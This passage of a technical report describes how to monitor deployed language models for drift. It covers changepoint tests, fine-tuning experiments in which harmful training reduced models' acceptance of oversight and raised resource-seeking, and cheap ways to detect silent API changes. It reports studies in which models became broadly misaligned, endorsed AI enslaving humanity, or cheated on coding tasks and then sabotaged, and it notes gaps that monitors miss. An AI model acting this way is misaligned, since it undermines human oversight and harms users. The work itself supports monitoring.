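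For each behaviour, the company writes 30 questions and six paraphrases of each. Every day it asks both versions all of them, on the same server and in both reasoning modes, and a fixed judge model marks each answer as acceptable or not. Each score is the difference between the two versions' percentages of acceptable answers. Each day produces one vector of 40 scores, based on 14,400 answers.

During a reference period of 60 days, both versions are the same model, so the differences should average zero and their spread measures the noise. If the company collected the same number of answers in less time, it would miss day-to-day variation. Kaplan found that readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

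Each week after the first month of monitoring, the company appends the latest 30 days to the 60 reference days. It tries every changepoint from day 60 to day 85 of this combined record. It divides each score by its standard deviation, then computes both statistics with the formulas for independent Gaussian means. The scan covers subsets of up to six scores. Ignoring correlations between scores avoids inverting a 40 × 40 matrix estimated from only 90 days.

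To set the thresholds, the company shuffles the 90 days 20,000 times, keeping each day's vector whole, and repeats the entire search for each shuffle. It chooses thresholds at which only 20 shuffles, or 0.1%, raise either alarm, with about half of them from each test. Over 52 weekly tests, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 5%. If the noise lasts for several days, the company should shuffle blocks of days instead.

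We can estimate the design's power from Bonferroni thresholds, which are probably somewhat stricter than those from shuffling. If each daily difference has a standard deviation of 3 points, in line with Kaplan's repeated measurements, these changes would raise an alarm about half the time:

| Time since the change | One score changes | All 40 scores change equally |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.2 points | 1.3 points |
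| 30 days | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |

The design would miss behaviours that aren't on the list and harmful responses that only a rare phrase triggers. Replacing some of the questions each month would broaden its coverage. While the versions are identical, the differences still average zero on new questions, but the company would have to check that the noise hasn't changed.

After an alarm, the company would work through these steps:

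1. Check the measurement. The approved version's own percentages should match those from the reference period. If they have moved, the cause may be the judge, the server or the sampling settings.
2. Write new questions about the behaviours that the scan selected and test both versions again. Selected effects tend to look larger than they are. A fall of about 18 points in one of Kaplan's preliminary runs became 12 points with new questions.
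3. Compare the probes with live traffic, and read conversations in which the selected behaviours appear.
4. Look for updates, new training data or changed instructions near the estimated changepoint.
5. Restore the approved version, suspend the affected feature, or accept the new behaviour after human review and start a new reference period.

If the selected behaviour is dangerous, the company should switch to the approved version as soon as it has ruled out a measurement fault, and look for the cause afterwards.

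## Whether drift in language models is sparse or dense

The 40-score design runs both statistics because an operator can't know in advance how many behaviours an update will change. Measurements on real language models suggest that whether drift is sparse or dense depends on whether the operator counts behaviours or weights. Retraining can visibly change a few behaviours while altering millions of weights.

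### Drift of known strength

Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on answers to 6,000 medical questions. A chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful and the rest were correct. For Qwen, Kaplan used eleven shares from 0 to 100%. Every copy received the same questions and the same amount of training.

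The reference in each comparison is the copy trained only on correct advice, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. A comparison with the unmodified models would have included these drops in the measured effect of the harmful advice.

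The main experiments covered three behaviours. On self-interest, the aligned answer declines resources or access that the task doesn't need. On oversight, it accepts being stopped or modified. The third set contains 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, which the model should refuse. The table gives the smallest shift, in percentage points, that typical comparisons would detect 80% of the time:

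| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

This unequal precision can make a change look sparser than it is. If Qwen worsened by 5 points on all three behaviours with reasoning on, the comparison would usually detect the shifts in self-interest and oversight but miss the one in harmful requests.

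### Why an overall score can miss a change

Before these experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of 47 questions on seven dimensions of behaviour, using Qwen with reasoning on. Training on entirely harmful advice changed the overall share of aligned answers by −2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), which is no detectable drift. The change in behaviour was sparse, affecting two of the seven dimensions. The self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

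Averaging makes such a change harder to detect, because a shift in one of seven scores moves the average by only a seventh as much, while the noise falls by a factor of only √7, or about 2.6. Opposite shifts can also cancel. If all seven dimensions counted equally, the other five must have risen by an average of about 3 points to bring the overall change to −2.6.

The linear statistic also pools all the scores, but it squares each shift before adding, so rises and falls both count as evidence. The scan statistic looks for the few largest shifts. To compare them, suppose that the seven scores are independent and that each change has a standard error of 6 points, roughly the precision of the self-interest result. Two scores fall by 18 and 16 points and the other five rise by 3.2. We give the average a 5% false alarm rate and the other two tests 2.5% each, and the scan checks only single scores:

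| Statistic | Value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average, in standard errors | −1.1 | ±2.0 |
| Linear, the sum of the squared shifts | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Scan, the largest squared shift | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The linear and scan tests would both narrowly raise an alarm, and the average would be far from raising one. But the average is the better test when all the scores fall together. If all seven fell by one standard error, the average would detect the change about 75% of the time and the sum of squares less than half the time. An operator worried about a general decline could run the average as a third test with its own share of the false alarm rate.

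The evidence for sparsity is provisional. The preliminary run used only about 25 probes per dimension, so it could detect only large shifts, and Kaplan warns that the other five dimensions may have shifted by smaller amounts. Seven dimensions are also too few for the distinction between sparse and dense to matter much.

Kaplan's method compares before-and-after versions that the experimenter already knows are different. A changepoint test on daily readings would need more data to detect the smallest shifts in the first table, because it must also search for the time of the change.

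### Reasoning hid most of the shift

The harmful training affected Qwen's answers very differently depending on whether the model reasoned first. The table shows the change in aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Oversight, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
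| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | −2.8 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −10.1 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −17.2 |

When Qwen's reasoning was on, Kaplan could not detect a shift in its self-interest until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew steadily with the harmful share. Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, and its self-interest score fell by 19 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.

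A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% copy, self-interest fell by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 points with up to 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence, the shift seemed to shrink from 23 points to 15, but this result is less certain.

The model doesn't seem to have been planning misaligned answers and then concealing them, since fewer than 2% of replies contained misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Fine-tuning on the same advice with reasoning included would help distinguish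 these explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

The number of behaviours that appear to change depends on settings such as reasoning. With reasoning on, the copy trained on entirely harmful advice shifted clearly on self-interest and harmful requests but not on oversight. With reasoning off, it shifted on all three, and a second judge's average rating of its replies to harmful requests fell by 3.1 points on a 1-to-7 scale. The seven-dimension run used reasoning throughout, so the same fine-tuned model might have shown a dense change with reasoning off.

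### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments found broad changes after narrow training. Kaplan summarises work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational.

According to the same summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned on six evaluations, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but the model remained misaligned when acting as an agent. An operator who monitored only chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

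Kaplan's experiments also show effects beyond the training topic. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points compared with training on prudent advice, although the self-interest questions were not about finance. For Qwen with reasoning on, the difference was only 6 points and marginal.

These results don't necessarily contradict the sparse pattern in the seven-dimension run. If a model becomes more eager to gain power in conversations about money, medicine and code alike, one score changes when each score covers a trait, but many change when each covers a topic. An operator who wants the scan to find such a change should organise the scores by trait.

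Broad effects can also be very weak. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code in 2025 and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. By our calculation, detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 1,600 independent answers from each version. Testing each question separately would almost certainly miss it. Counting misaligned answers across all questions works much better, and decreases on some questions are unlikely to offset increases on others, because rates this close to zero can hardly fall.

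The clear shifts came from changes to the weights, and reading harmful advice may not be enough to cause drift. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt before each question, and the unmodified Qwen's self-interest score stayed within one point of its score with correct examples. But this test used reasoning, which could have hidden a weaker effect.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It reports that only 5 to 30% of the weights changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed 85 to 94%.

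The figures for reinforcement learning depend heavily on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. At this tolerance, 4% of one model's weights had changed, but the figure rose to 28% when the tolerance was a thousand times smaller. Their appendix includes another model in which 47% of the weights had changed at the looser tolerance, well outside the headline range.

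A fixed tolerance is a poor choice because all the models stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.001, the gap is about 0.000008, so the tolerance misses a change of one step. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so any stored change exceeds the tolerance. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that adjusts for these gaps and found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in a different set of models.

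#### Changes that rounding hides

Storing weights in bfloat16 can make a dense update look sparse. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared models after consecutive training steps. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. An update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the rounded value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded weight changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

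In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights changed between one transfer and the next in the bfloat16 and 32-bit copies of a 30-billion-parameter model. In the bfloat16 copy, 0.6 to 0.7% of the weights changed, compared with more than 99% in the 32-bit copy. When they rounded the weights to an 8-bit format, 0.07% changed.

| Comparison | Source | Weights changed |
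|---|---|---|
| Before and after reinforcement learning, fixed tolerance | Mukherjee and colleagues | 5–30% |
| Before and after reinforcement learning, adjusted for rounding | Zhu and colleagues | 8–64% |
| Consecutive steps, bfloat16 | Miahi and Belilovsky | about 1% |
| Consecutive transfers, bfloat16 | Hu and colleagues | 0.6–0.7% |
| Consecutive transfers, 32-bit | Hu and colleagues | over 99% |

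Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the clearest evidence that rounding affects how sparse the weight updates are. When they repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate also removed most of the sparsity.

Rounding doesn't explain everything, because small updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy. If a weight keeps moving in one direction, its rounded value eventually changes too. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that reinforcement learning tends to change certain parts of a model more than others. In one block of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they compared the weights changed by five training runs with different data and methods. For any two runs, an average of about 58% of the weights changed by either run were changed by both, compared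 with about 43% expected by chance.

The share of weights that change also depends on the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. In another model, a preference-training method left only 7% unchanged when the data was unlike the model's usual output. A model learning from its own answers needs less adjustment, so many of its updates may be too small to survive rounding.

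#### Sparse updates are dense for the test

Changepoint theory defines "sparse" much more strictly. Five percent of a billion weights is 50 million, but the linear test starts to outperform the scan when roughly √d weights change, which is about 32,000 here. A change to 5% of the weights would count as sparse only in a model with fewer than 400 of them. The 8-bit figure of 0.07% is also far too high. In a model with 30 billion weights, it amounts to about 20 million, while √d is about 173,000.

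Pooling should therefore suit most updates of this kind if an operator monitors one gradient per weight. The number of changed weights is only a rough guide, because the √d rule assumes that they shift by similar amounts relative to the noise. If a few thousand weights carried most of the signal, the scan could still do better. The linear test also needs a very accurate noise estimate in models this large.

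A large change in the weights also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. Changes in the weights, scaled by the Fisher information, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. An operator who cares about lost abilities therefore has good reason to monitor outputs as well as weights.

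### How much an unchanged model varies

Outputs vary even when a model hasn't changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to two models at temperature zero, a setting that should always select the most likely next token. The number of different answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini (about seven different answers in 30 runs) and 0.09 for a local Llama model (about three).

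Small changes in the wording of the prompts raised these figures to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was new. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so much of this variation may be harmless paraphrasing. Nicholson also calls the local model both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. The results still show why a monitor can't detect drift just by checking whether today's answer matches yesterday's.

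Answers vary less when they are compared by content. Kaplan writes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated their questions to a version of ChatGPT and reported conflicting answers in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases.

Some of the variation comes from the servers. A provider usually processes several users' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can slightly change the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips. An operator should therefore collect reference data under the same traffic and on the same hardware as the monitored data, or changes in either could set off the alarm.

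### Detecting silent changes behind an API

People who use a model through a provider's API usually can't inspect its weights. The provider may replace the model, compress it to save money or change its hidden instructions without telling them. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected the problem. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. If each request independently had a 16% chance of being affected, ten test requests would have a 17% chance of missing the faults entirely.

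Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from an API with text from a reference copy of the model. With about ten answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models, and found that the distribution of answers from 11 of them differed from that of the original weights.

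In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use far less text. They send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They average each token's log-probability separately over ten requests before a possible change and ten after it, then average the absolute differences across tokens. Shuffling the 20 responses between the two groups shows how large this final average gets by chance. Like the linear statistic, it pools evidence from every component.

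They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. About 91.5% of the time, a randomly chosen comparison of an original model with an altered version gave a higher statistic than a comparison of an original model with itself. The figure was 87.8% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for the method of Gao and colleagues. The difference between the log-probability method and the algebra test could be due to chance. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Gao's method.

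The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on conversations unrelated to the letter "x". The training used bfloat16 and a very low learning rate, so rounding probably left most weights unchanged. The detection suggests that even a small update can slightly change outputs unrelated to its subject, which favours pooled tests for detecting that something has changed. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters was much harder to detect, probably because it changed the weights much less over the same number of steps.

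Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. No provider confirmed any of them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

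In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only a model's answers, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears.

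Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one token's logit, the raw score from which the model calculates probabilities, by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change 80% of the time would take about 630,000 answers from each version of the model. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 73%, and about 66 answers from each version are enough. If one token is clearly ahead, however, lowering the temperature makes a small change almost impossible to detect, so the test needs prompts on which the top tokens are nearly tied.

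To find suitable prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send many random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. This search took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the APIs they tested. They then collect more answers to the selected prompts as a reference. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried. The method was as accurate as methods that use log-probabilities, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only answers.

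These tests can't distinguish a switch to a new chip from a change that makes the model more dangerous. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their test as a frequent, cheap check that triggers a fuller investigation, which could include behavioural probes like Kaplan's. The frequent check should also compare the model with a fixed reference, because a moving reference can hide slow drift.
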